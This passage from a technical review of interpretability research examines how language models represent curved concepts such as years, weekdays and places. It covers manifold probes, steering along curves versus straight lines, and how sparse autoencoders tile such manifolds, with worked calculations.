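where z is the concept's value, φ(z) is its point on the manifold and η is the contribution of everything else in the text. Modell assumes that η is independent of z. The manifold can then be written as

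φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

where each f is a readable function and each u is the direction along which the model encodes it.

An ordinary linear probe fixes the function, for example f(z) = z for the year, and looks for weights w that predict it. The Manifold Probe looks for the function and the weights together, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)² dz

The second term penalises large weights, and the third penalises functions that bend sharply. Without a constraint on f, f = 0 and w = 0 would be a perfect but useless answer, so f must have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The probe then finds the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

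This search has an exact solution. Write f as a weighted sum of simple, fixed curves, with the weights in a list β. For any given β, ordinary ridge regression gives the best w. Substituting that w back into the loss leaves an expression in β alone, βᵀMβ, with

M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ₂R

Each row of H holds the centred values of the simple curves for one example. The matrix A turns a list of target values into the regression's predictions for them, so I − A measures what the regression misses, and R measures bending. With Σ = HᵀH/n for n examples, the condition on the size of f becomes βᵀΣβ = 1. The best functions are therefore the solutions of

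Mβ = νΣβ

with the smallest eigenvalues ν, and each ν is the loss for its function. A second regression then finds the directions. Each u is the average of f(z)·(x − x̄), where x̄ is the average activation.

To illustrate both stages, suppose a concept has three equally common values, early, middle and late. Let f₁ take the values −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and let f₂ take 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. The model stores 3f₁ in its first coordinate and f₂ in its second, with independent noise of variance 1 added to each. With many examples and no penalties, the probe first finds f₁, predicting 90% of its variance, and then f₂, predicting 50%. The fitted directions are (3, 0) and (0, 1), which place the three values on a curve at (−3.67, 0.71), (0, −1.41) and (3.67, 0.71). If a third coordinate held an unrelated feature with a variance of 100, PCA would find that coordinate first, but the probe's results wouldn't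 change.

The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy in real text. If song titles from the 1960s differ in style from those of the 2010s, the average effect of style in each year becomes part of the fitted manifold. The probe can't separate the model's representation of a date from other things that change with the date. It also needs many examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models, unless PCA first reduces the number of dimensions.

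### Years and places in Llama 2

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2-7b with the two datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected for their linear probes. After filtering, one contained 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 with their release dates, and the other contained 17,381 places in the United States with their coordinates. Each input was a short string such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" or "Lake of the Ozarks", and the probe used the activation at the last token. Modell trained the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

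For the works, the most readable function was very close to the year itself, so Gurnee and Tegmark's probe had found the best single function, but others were readable too. Modell took the five most readable functions at layer 16 and rotated them so that each was close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades. The probe predicted them imprecisely, explaining between 34% and 44% of their variance on test data.

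The places gave a less map-like result. The best function was more readable than either latitude or longitude, and three functions stood out from the rest, although a flat map needs only two coordinates. After a similar rotation, many of the top 32 functions picked out individual states. A function that is high in Texas and low elsewhere may reflect position on a map, but the model could also have learned which state a place belongs to from texts that mention the two together.

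Modell then tested whether the time manifold affects the model's answers. The experiment used 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade, in prompts that the model completed with a release year. At the last token of the title, Modell changed the activation to

x + 100·φ(z)

where z was the target year and φ was a three-dimensional manifold fitted at that layer. Trying 70 target years in each of 32 layers took 2,240 interventions per prompt. The measure of success was the probability of a completion within two years of the target.

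The interventions worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15, and by layer 20 the results matched those of the unmodified model. Engels and colleagues' weekday interventions stopped working at a similar depth, when the model had copied the day to a later token. Modell claims only that the interventions have "some success" in moving completions towards the target. The model usually still produced a valid year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

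The factor of 100 pushes the activation far from the manifold, into a region where natural activations don't occur. The experiment therefore tests the direction from the manifold's centre to each year, not the year's position on the curve. A straight line would still be a poor substitute for the curve. On a line through the centre, all later-than-average years lie in the same direction, and the differences in their distance from the centre would largely disappear when the model rescales its activations. Steering towards 2000 and 2015 separately therefore requires a curve. However, Modell compares the interventions only with unmodified runs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better the curve works than a single direction for "later".

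### Along the curve or straight across

Wurgaft and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages as in their distance tests. They moved the layer-28 activation at the prompt's last token from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps. One path followed a spline through the averages for the answers in between, and the other was a straight line.

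Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along straight lines, the probability jumped between values that weren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of the path, tokens unrelated to the concept were sometimes more probable than any of its values.

They measured this against the curve fitted to the model's average output distributions. At each step, they calculated the distance −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) between the output p and the nearest distribution q on that curve, then added up these distances over the path. In a second experiment, they chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search never used the activation curve as a target, but its result usually moved towards that curve. The last two columns of the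 table give R² for how closely each path follows the activation curve.

| Task | Distance, spline | Distance, straight line | R², search result | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

A simple calculation reproduces the jumps. Suppose the remaining layers turn activations into scores linearly, and that Monday's average activation gives scores of 10, 4, 2 and 1 to the days from Monday to Thursday, while Thursday's gives 1, 2, 4 and 10. Halfway along the straight line between them, the scores are 5.5, 3, 3 and 5.5. Neither Tuesday nor Wednesday has the highest score anywhere on the line, so the top answer jumps from Monday to Thursday. The spline avoids this because it passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday,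 which come from prompts with those answers.

A path made of straight pieces, from Monday's average to Tuesday's and so on, would pass through the same points as the spline. The experiment therefore shows that intermediate values lie away from the direct line, but not that a smooth curve between neighbours is better than a chain of short straight lines. The comparison is also uneven because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with an average, while spline steering changed only the top 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation.

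The backward search is better evidence that the activation curve isn't just an artefact of the fit. But it covered only the first 32 principal components, and the R² leaves out movement in directions that the activation curve hardly uses. Even with this omission, which favours a high score, the R² for ages reached only 0.47.

The method also works on surfaces. In a 5-by-5 grid of words that the model had learned from the prompt, moving along one fitted coordinate changed the row and hardly affected the column, while moving along the other did the opposite. Moving in straight lines again produced jumps. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the weekday circle has a second coordinate related to uncertainty. As the questions added more days, the model's answers became less certain, and the circles for different ranges of added days stacked into something like a cylinder. Moving around each of the first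 three circles kept the days in order.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested a small video model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Distances along its activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because they computed the "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations, which built in some agreement between the two curves. The images are more convincing, since moving along the curve produced a car that drove smoothly up the hill, while moving in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars.

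### How much steering can establish

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the part of the activation that the experimenter changed. How much it reveals about the model's computation depends on where the change is made. Layer 28 is so close to the output that steering there may change only which answer the model gives. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they manipulated outputs directly and left intermediate quantities for future work. Modell changed the title's activation in earlier layers, so later layers still had to pass the date on to the output. Engels and colleagues ran a stronger test of computation because they changed the starting weekday and the model still had to do the addition.

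A response to steering also doesn't prove that the model depends on the same subspace in ordinary use. The model might have another copy of the information, or a large artificial push might trigger effects that natural activations never cause. Removing the information tests whether the model depends on it. The noise experiment by Tiblias and colleagues and the deletion of the count subspace in Claude 3.5 Haiku both damaged performance without moving the activation to a chosen value. Neither steering nor removal is enough by itself, but a subspace that passes both tests is very likely part of the mechanism.

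A good match can also come from the flexibility of the fitted map rather than the structure of the model. Wurgaft and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that researchers can match a network to misleading explanations if they may describe its internal variables with arbitrarily complex maps. Fitting the curve to naturally occurring activations and requiring it to be smooth both limit this flexibility, but a spline can pass through almost any seven averages, so its fit to them is weak evidence.

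A harder test would fit the weekday curve without any prompts whose answer is Wednesday, then move an activation to where the curve predicts Wednesday should be. The test could compare this with moving an activation to the midpoint of the straight line between Tuesday and Thursday. On an ideal circle, both points lie in Wednesday's direction, but the midpoint is only 0.62 of the radius from the centre. Moving to either point might therefore make "Wednesday" the top answer, and the evidence for the curve would have to come from the rest of the output distribution, such as how much probability remains on the neighbouring days.

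## How a dictionary of directions can encode a curve

A researcher can fit a curve to weekday activations using the day each prompt mentions as a label, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It can still reach a low reconstruction error, because enough directions can approximate any curve. The open questions are which atoms (dictionary directions) the SAE uses at each point on a curve, and how many it uses for the whole curve.

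### Sums of points on curves

Bhalla and colleagues start from a model of activations that they call an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the manifolds i that are active in the text

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and fᵢ places that point in activation space, inside a flat subspace of kᵢ dimensions. Only a few manifolds are active at once. If the kᵢ of all the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of activation space, the manifolds are in superposition. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use this model as a case where they can define success exactly, and they don't claim that real activations fit it.

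The model resembles the multidimensional formula of Engels and colleagues, but also requires each feature's values to lie on a smooth, compact shape. A ray or a cone extends infinitely, so it meets this requirement only if the feature's strength has a maximum.

Most older methods for finding manifolds assign each data point to a single manifold, which fails when an activation combines points from several. A dictionary of points has the same problem. It stores landmarks and rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of them. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1 and the months on another, in a perpendicular plane. For texts that mention both, each landmark has to represent a combination such as "a Tuesday in March", and its month component puts it at least 1 away from the weekday circle. Covering every combination takes 84 landmarks. A dictionary of directions needs only seven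 atoms for the days and twelve for the months, because it adds their contributions. Leaving out the month atoms then isolates the weekday.

### One group of atoms or many

An SAE *captures* a manifold at precision ε if some fixed set of atoms, no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension k, rebuilds every point x on it:

‖x − Σ zⱼ(x)·dⱼ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the atoms in the set

For a loop of months in three dimensions, the same three atoms would reconstruct January, June and December with different coefficients. The three coefficients together would specify the month, so no single atom would represent one.

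An SAE with atoms to spare can instead use different atoms in different places. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of this tiling:

- *Shattering*: each atom covers its own stretch of the manifold and overlaps little with the others. A larger manifold needs more atoms, whatever its ambient dimension.
- *Dilution*: several redundant atoms fire at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold. The groups overlap heavily, but no set of k atoms accounts for the whole shape.

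The definitions can be restated in terms of which atoms fire together. Bhalla and colleagues fit a statistical model that gives each pair of atoms a coupling J. It is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other atoms. For a group G of atoms that may cover one manifold, they compute

ρ(G) = the average of sign(J) over all pairs in G

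In capture, the group has about k atoms and ρ is close to 1. In shattering, the group has many more atoms and ρ is close to −1. In dilution, the group is also large, but it mixes positive and negative couplings and ρ lies in between.

The researcher has to choose a threshold for the magnitude of ρ. Suppose twelve atoms are spaced evenly around a circle and only neighbouring atoms have positive couplings. Then 12 of the 66 pairs are positive and ρ is −0.64, which counts as shattering under a threshold of 0.5 but as dilution under a threshold of 0.7.

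### A guarantee for capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions:

- The manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, and some k atoms of the dictionary span exactly that subspace.
- The *coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, is below 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE rebuilds every point of the manifold with an error of at most e.

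An idealised sparse encoder then captures the manifold at a precision proportional to e. The limit on coherence tightens quickly as k grows, from 1/3 for a plane to 1/5 for three dimensions and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This limit comes from older work on sparse representations. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, looked for the sparsest way to write a signal as a combination of dictionary entries that aren't perpendicular. A theorem from that literature, restated in *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data*, guarantees that a combination of k entries is the sparsest possible if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, or equivalently if μ < 1/(2k − 1). Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, gives a condition under which the sparsest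 combination is found by *orthogonal matching pursuit*, which picks one entry at a time and recalculates all the coefficients after each choice. This procedure is the idealised encoder in the theorem.

A short argument shows why low coherence helps. Let c be the code that rebuilds a point exactly from the right k atoms, and let z be any other code that has at most k active atoms and an error of at most e. The difference z − c involves at most 2k atoms, and for any 2k atoms with coherence μ,

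‖D(z − c)‖² ≥ (1 − (2k − 1)μ)·‖z − c‖²

The left side is at most e², so z can differ from c by at most e/√(1 − (2k − 1)μ). For a plane and a coherence of 0.2, this bound is 1.6 times the error. It grows without limit as the coherence approaches 1/3.

The argument fails if z has many more active atoms, because a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in many ways. Bhalla and colleagues therefore say that the sparsity must match the manifold's ambient dimension. Their theorem covers one manifold at a time, but a real activation contains several. Four active manifolds of three dimensions each would require up to 12 active atoms to capture.

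A trained SAE also lacks the idealised encoder. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, whereas an SAE computes each code in a single pass through one shared encoder. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, call the resulting loss of quality the *amortization gap*. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of a linear map and a non-linear step must have such a gap. An SAE can therefore activate the wrong atoms even when its dictionary meets the theorem's conditions.

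### Codes that cannot be negative

The theorem has a more basic problem with loops. Its proof lets coefficients take either sign, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but an SAE's coefficients can't be negative. Two atoms span a plane, but their non-negative combinations fill only the wedge between them. For any two atoms in the plane, some point on a unit circle around the origin has no positive dot product with either. The best reconstruction of that point is zero, with an error of 1. No SAE can therefore capture the circle under the strict definition, which allows only two atoms for it.

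Three atoms can reach the whole plane, and in general k + 1 atoms can reach all of a k-dimensional subspace. But so many atoms in so few dimensions can't be different enough from each other. The *Welch bound*, as *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* states it, gives the lowest coherence that n directions in m dimensions can have:

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

With n = k + 1 and m = k, the right side is 1/k, which exceeds 1/(2k − 1) for k > 1. In the plane, the best choice is three atoms 120° apart, but their coherence is 0.5, and the theorem requires less than 0.33. A dictionary that could cover a loop around the origin with non-negative coefficients therefore violates the theorem's conditions.

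Bhalla and colleagues move any offset of the manifold into the SAE's bias, but this doesn't solve the problem. With a bias of (−1, −1), two perpendicular atoms can rebuild the whole circle using the coefficients 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. However, the SAE adds its bias to every reconstruction. On a text with no weekday, both atoms would need a coefficient of 1 to cancel the bias, so features that should be inactive on most texts would be active on all of them.

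A dictionary can capture a loop that sits to one side of the origin if the part shared by all the loop's points is large enough relative to its radius. The weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral may form a cone, with a part shared by all seven days and a circle around it. Suppose the circle has radius r and its centre lies at a distance h from the origin. Three perpendicular atoms, arranged symmetrically around the shared direction, can rebuild every day with non-negative coefficients as long as r is at most 0.71h. These atoms meet the theorem's conditions and are inactive when the text mentions no weekday.

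### The circle by hand

Even where capture is possible, training may not favour it. A unit circle around the origin is simple enough to work out. Place n atoms evenly around it, an angle a = 360°/n apart. A point at an angle φ past one atom, on the way to the next, is an exact combination of those two, with coefficients

sin(a − φ)/sin a and sin φ/sin a

A point on a unit circle can be written as a weighted sum of the two unit-length dictionary atoms on either side of it. If the atoms are an angle a apart and the point is at an angle φ from one of them, the two coefficients add up to cos(φ − a/2)/cos(a/2). This sum is 1 at an atom and rises to 1/cos(a/2) halfway between two atoms. With three evenly spaced atoms, the halfway point is 60° from both neighbours and both coefficients are 1, so the sum is 2. With twelve atoms, the sum at the halfway point is 1.04.

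| Atoms | Sum of coefficients, halfway | Sum of coefficients, average | Mean squared error with one active atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

With two active atoms the reconstruction is exact in every row, so an SAE with an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the coefficients, has a lower loss when the tiling is finer. The sum is at least 1, because atoms of length 1 can't otherwise add up to a vector of length 1. With n atoms, the average excess over 1 is roughly π²/(3n²), so adding more atoms soon makes little difference. With λ = 0.1, going from three atoms to twelve lowers the penalty by 0.063 per activation, and going from twelve to infinitely many lowers it by only another 0.002.

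The last column covers an SAE that can use only one active atom for each point on the circle. The error is smallest when it uses the nearest atom, at an angle φ from the point, with a coefficient of cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. With twelve evenly spaced atoms, the largest error is sin 15°, or about 0.26. With n atoms, the mean squared error is close to π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of atoms cuts it to about a quarter.

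A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so whether it benefits from tiling a curve depends on how many atoms it can activate at once. If it can use two on a circle, a dictionary of three atoms is enough for an exact reconstruction, but if it can use only one, every extra atom in the dictionary reduces the error. The limit on active atoms is more restrictive for curves that span more dimensions. Reconstructing a point on a curve that spans six dimensions can take six active atoms, whereas two neighbouring atoms in a fine tiling give a close approximation and leave the other four for other features.

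An SAE's encoder can only approximate these ideal coefficients. With twelve atoms, each atom's ideal coefficient has a sharp peak where the point passes the atom, but the encoder applies a ReLU to a weighted sum, which gives a bump with a rounded top.

Similar bumps appear in neuroscience-inspired models designed to preserve similarities between inputs. According to *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), the best responses to points on a circle under one objective of this kind are cosines of the angle, cut off at a certain width. *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) explains why non-negative outputs lead to tiling. The objective favors perpendicular codes for dissimilar inputs, and two non-negative codes can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both.

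### Sharing one dictionary among many features

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty tiled a circle more finely as they grew, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of atoms. This may not matter for a single circle, but in a dictionary that represents many features, each atom used for a common manifold leaves one fewer for rare features.

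To work out how an SAE should divide its atoms, they adapt a model from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which describes how a neural network divides its capacity among parts of its training data. They assume that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each atom serves only one feature. The expected loss is then a sum over features,

Σ pᵢ·L(nᵢ), with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

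where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is its number of atoms, and N is the size of the dictionary. For a simple yes-or-no feature, one atom does all the work. The best plan is then one atom for each of the N most common features, so a larger dictionary always finds more of them.

For manifolds, they let the loss fall gradually, as L(n) = n^(−β), and the frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+α)). At the optimum, one more atom must save the same amount on every learned feature, since otherwise moving an atom from one feature to another would reduce the total. An extra atom for feature i saves about β·pᵢ·nᵢ^(−β−1). Setting this equal for all features gives

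nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

Let R be the rank of the rarest learned feature, which gets a single atom. Then nᵢ = (R/i)^γ, and adding up all the atoms gives

N = R^γ·(1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + R^(−γ))

If β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows with R in such a way that R is about (1 − γ)N. The SAE learns a fixed share of N features. If β is smaller than α, the sum levels off at a constant, and R grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). The number of learned features per atom then falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. For a million atoms and α = 0.5, the formula gives roughly:

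| β | Atoms for the most common feature | Features learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 500,000 |
| 0.25 | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.05 | 350,000 | 7,500 |

The total loss falls as N^(−α) when α < β and as N^(−β) when β < α. Both are smooth power laws, so a steadily falling loss doesn't show whether the extra atoms represent new features.

The circle with one active atom has β = 2, so loops are not the main concern. On a manifold of intrinsic dimension D, the spacing between n atoms shrinks only as n^(−1/D), so the squared error with one active atom shrinks as n^(−2/D). With α = 0.5, this code enters the bad regime when D exceeds 4. Brill gives a similar exponent, c/D, where c is at least 2 for piecewise constant approximations and at least 4 for piecewise linear ones. Using several neighbouring atoms to represent each point resembles a piecewise linear approximation, so it can raise the dimension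 at which the problem begins.

A single bad manifold is enough. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were yes-or-no features, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million atoms learned only 3 million features. The same balancing rule reproduces this result. If n atoms go to the manifold and R is the rank of the rarest learned feature, the savings are equal when

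β·n^(−(1+β)) = R^(−1.5)

For β = 0.05 and n = 97 million, R comes out at about 2.9 million.

### Are real dictionaries in the bad regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this open because nobody knows α or β for a real language model. To estimate α, they ranked the atoms of two Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models, by how often each atom fires. Between the 100th and the 10,000th atom, the frequencies followed power laws with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They interpreted these slopes as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. At face value, a negative α is good news because any positive β exceeds it.

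Tiling can also flatten the slope, because when a common feature is divided among many atoms, each fires rarely. In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, if one atom fires each time a feature occurs, each atom for the most common feature fires only about twice as often as the atom for the rarest learned feature. We would therefore expect a shallow slope in either regime. Michaud and colleagues also consider a "highly speculative" estimate of α, between 0.07 and 0.34, based on the rate at which language models improve with size.

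To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 atoms and had not levelled off by the end. This exponent is below all of their estimates of α. However, their loss includes the L1 penalty, part of which tiling cannot remove, so the part of the loss that more atoms can reduce probably falls faster than this exponent suggests.

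When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension. This happened with ReLU SAEs and also with JumpReLU SAEs, which set every coefficient below a learned threshold to zero. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the bad regime, because real features vary in strength, as the weekday cones do.

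The circle suggests a reason. With four atoms along the positive and negative axes, a ReLU encoder without offsets can compute the exact coefficients at any radius. At radius 1, these coefficients sum to 4/π, or 1.27, on average. Without offsets, adding atoms can't lower this average, because each encoder row of length w contributes w/π to it and exact reconstruction requires the row lengths to total at least 4. Offsets can narrow the part of the circle where each atom is active, but they work badly when the feature's strength varies, as in Olah and Batson's toy network.

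This reasoning doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, which Michaud and colleagues didn't test on these shapes. TopK keeps the largest coefficients even when they are small, so it selects the same atoms for a weak feature as for a strong one. If the budget allows only one active atom for a circle, finer tiling keeps reducing the error at every radius. Michaud and colleagues are unsure what happens on rippled manifolds, which have few intrinsic dimensions but bend through many ambient ones.

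Michaud and colleagues also looked for traces of fine tiling in trained dictionaries. If many atoms tile one small manifold, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarities between nearest neighbours were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the atoms that did fire in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. They wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold there and then lost some of the tiles during training.

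An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had a larger share of nearly parallel atoms, but these may be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent. The absence of near-duplicates in a language model's dictionary is also weak evidence, because a search for nearly parallel atoms could miss the high-dimensional manifolds that would absorb the most atoms. Neighbouring atoms on a circle reach a similarity of 0.97 once there are about 26 of them, but ten thousand atoms spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions would have similarities of only about 0.8 with their nearest neighbours.

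## What trained dictionaries do with manifolds, and how to get the manifolds back

In theory, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could represent a manifold with one compact group of atoms, a separate atom for each stretch, or an overlapping mixture. To see which happens, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs first on artificial data containing manifolds they had built, then on activations from the language model Llama 3.1-8B.

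### Forty-eight shapes with known answers

The artificial data contain eight kinds of shape: line segments, circles, flat disks, spheres, tori, helices, Möbius strips and Swiss rolls, which are sheets rolled into a spiral. Each kind comes in six versions with different proportions, for a total of 48 manifolds. The researchers rescaled the shapes so that none would dominate the reconstruction error, and placed each in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make one artificial activation, they picked four manifolds at random, took a random point on each, summed the points and added a tiny amount of noise.

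They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these sums and varied k, the number of active atoms per input, from 3 to 25. To score how well an SAE captured each manifold, they allowed the manifold only as many atoms as it has ambient dimensions. They chose the atoms whose directions best explained the manifold's points, set every other coefficient to zero, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the chosen atoms reproduced.

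The score was highest near k = 4, the number of manifolds in each sum. With a smaller k, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and with a larger k, many redundant atoms fired at each point.

A peak near k = 4 is puzzling because it leaves one active atom for each of the four manifolds, and one atom can't span even the plane of a circle. The eight kinds of shape have 2.6 ambient dimensions on average, so capturing four manifolds fully should take 10 or 11 active atoms. In the same experiment, the atoms sorted most cleanly into one group per manifold when k was between about 8 and 16, which fits this estimate better. The peak therefore shows where a small group of atoms captured a manifold best, not that the group captured it fully.

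### Years, weekdays and temperatures in Llama

For the language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, TopK, JumpReLU, *BatchTopK* and *Matryoshka* SAEs on layer-19 activations from 500 million tokens of text. BatchTopK limits the average number of active atoms over a batch of inputs instead of the number on each input. Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own, so the smallest part has to learn the most general features. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the main analysis covered only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

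The researchers traced manifolds for nine concepts, including temperature, colour, weekday, year and political bias, mostly by recording the activation at the last token of template sentences such as "They are {age} years old." For some concepts, they also checked that moving along the manifold changes the model's output. When they moved an activation through the average activations for successive temperatures, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly.

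Bhalla and colleagues then repeated the capture test. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, the explained variance kept rising as atoms were added, and levelled off only when their number was well above each manifold's ambient dimension. No small group of atoms spanned a typical manifold, although an average could hide an individual concept or SAE that did better. They conclude that trained SAEs dilute manifolds across many partly redundant atoms.

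Plotting an atom's activation against the concept's value gives what neuroscientists call a *tuning curve*. Most atoms had smooth, hill-shaped curves that overlapped with their neighbours', like the count-sensitive atoms in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, describes a temperature manifold where an atom automatically labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other.

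The pattern for years was more complicated, with some atoms carrying information about the decade and others firing on years with the same final digit. Llama's tokenizer splits a year such as 1987 into "198" and "7", and the activations came from the last token. An atom that fires on 1967, 1977 and 1987 may therefore be responding to the token "7" rather than to a position on a curve of years.

The researchers also sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the weekday manifold and coloured each point by its most active atom. The atoms divided the space by weekday, but the shape of the boundaries depended on the type of SAE. TopK atoms separated the days by angle, while atoms trained with an L1 penalty separated them with flat boundaries.

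### Can manifolds explain the known problems of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds at least partly explain several problems other researchers had reported. This is mostly a hypothesis, since they didn't test whether each problem is worse for atoms that cover a manifold.

*Feature splitting* is the best-supported case. As dictionaries grow, several specific atoms often replace one general atom, and Anthropic researchers have compared dictionaries of different sizes to arrange atoms in a family tree. On the manifold account, the specific atoms are smaller tiles of one shape. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that an L1 penalty encourages splitting when a feature's values fill a sphere. For example, suppose two perpendicular atoms span a plane, and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 times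 the sum of the coefficients. The penalty shrinks both coefficients by 0.1, which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1) on points between the atoms. A third atom halfway between them has a dot product of 0.14 with that error, which exceeds the penalty of 0.1 per unit. Using the third atom therefore lowers the loss, even though the first two could already reach every point between them.

The proof doesn't apply to TopK, but Dalili and Mahdavi also tested TopK SAEs on artificial features. When they cut the number of active atoms from 64 to 32, the number of atoms that carried most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to about 647. For a four-dimensional feature, that number stayed near 8. This is direct evidence that features with many dimensions can cause splitting when the SAE is allowed too few active atoms.

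However, the tiling argument may overstate the problem for language models. Dalili and Mahdavi's lower bound on the number of atoms assumes that a feature covers a whole patch of directions in its subspace. A curve that bends through six dimensions covers far less, so it needs fewer atoms. Tiling may also stop early when a feature's strength varies, as in the experiments by Michaud and colleagues. And splitting doesn't require a manifold. A small dictionary may have room only for an "animal" atom, while a larger one can add atoms for dogs and birds because they are separate categories that occur often enough to justify them.

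In *absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024, a general atom fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, an atom for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because the atom for that word also represents its first letter. Sparsity alone can explain this. Let p and q be perpendicular unit directions for "starts with S" and the word "short", so that the activation is p + q. Two separate atoms need coefficients of 1 each, which sum to 2, while a single merged atom, (p + q)/√2, needs a coefficient of only 1.41. An L1 penalty therefore favours the merged atom, and a TopK SAE uses one of its k active atoms instead of two. This calculation assumes only that the general feature is present whenever the specific one is, so neither feature has to lie on a curve.

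Dictionaries also differ between training runs, as Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many tilings of the same manifold are equally good, so different runs may settle on different ones. They compared their own SAEs and found that the atoms' directions matched poorly, while the atoms' coordinates for points on a particular manifold matched well. But these SAEs reconstruct activations accurately, so their coefficients have to preserve the manifold's shape whatever caused the atoms to differ. The comparison also mixed different types of SAE, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed.

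Equivalent tilings can explain a large mismatch between dictionaries only if the tiles are coarse or the manifold has many dimensions. On a circle, twelve evenly spaced atoms work just as well after a 15° rotation, but each original atom still has a partner in the rotated dictionary with a cosine similarity of 0.97. With three atoms and a 60° rotation, the best match drops to 0.5. One could test this explanation directly by training SAEs that differ only in their seeds and checking whether atoms on manifolds match worse than other atoms.

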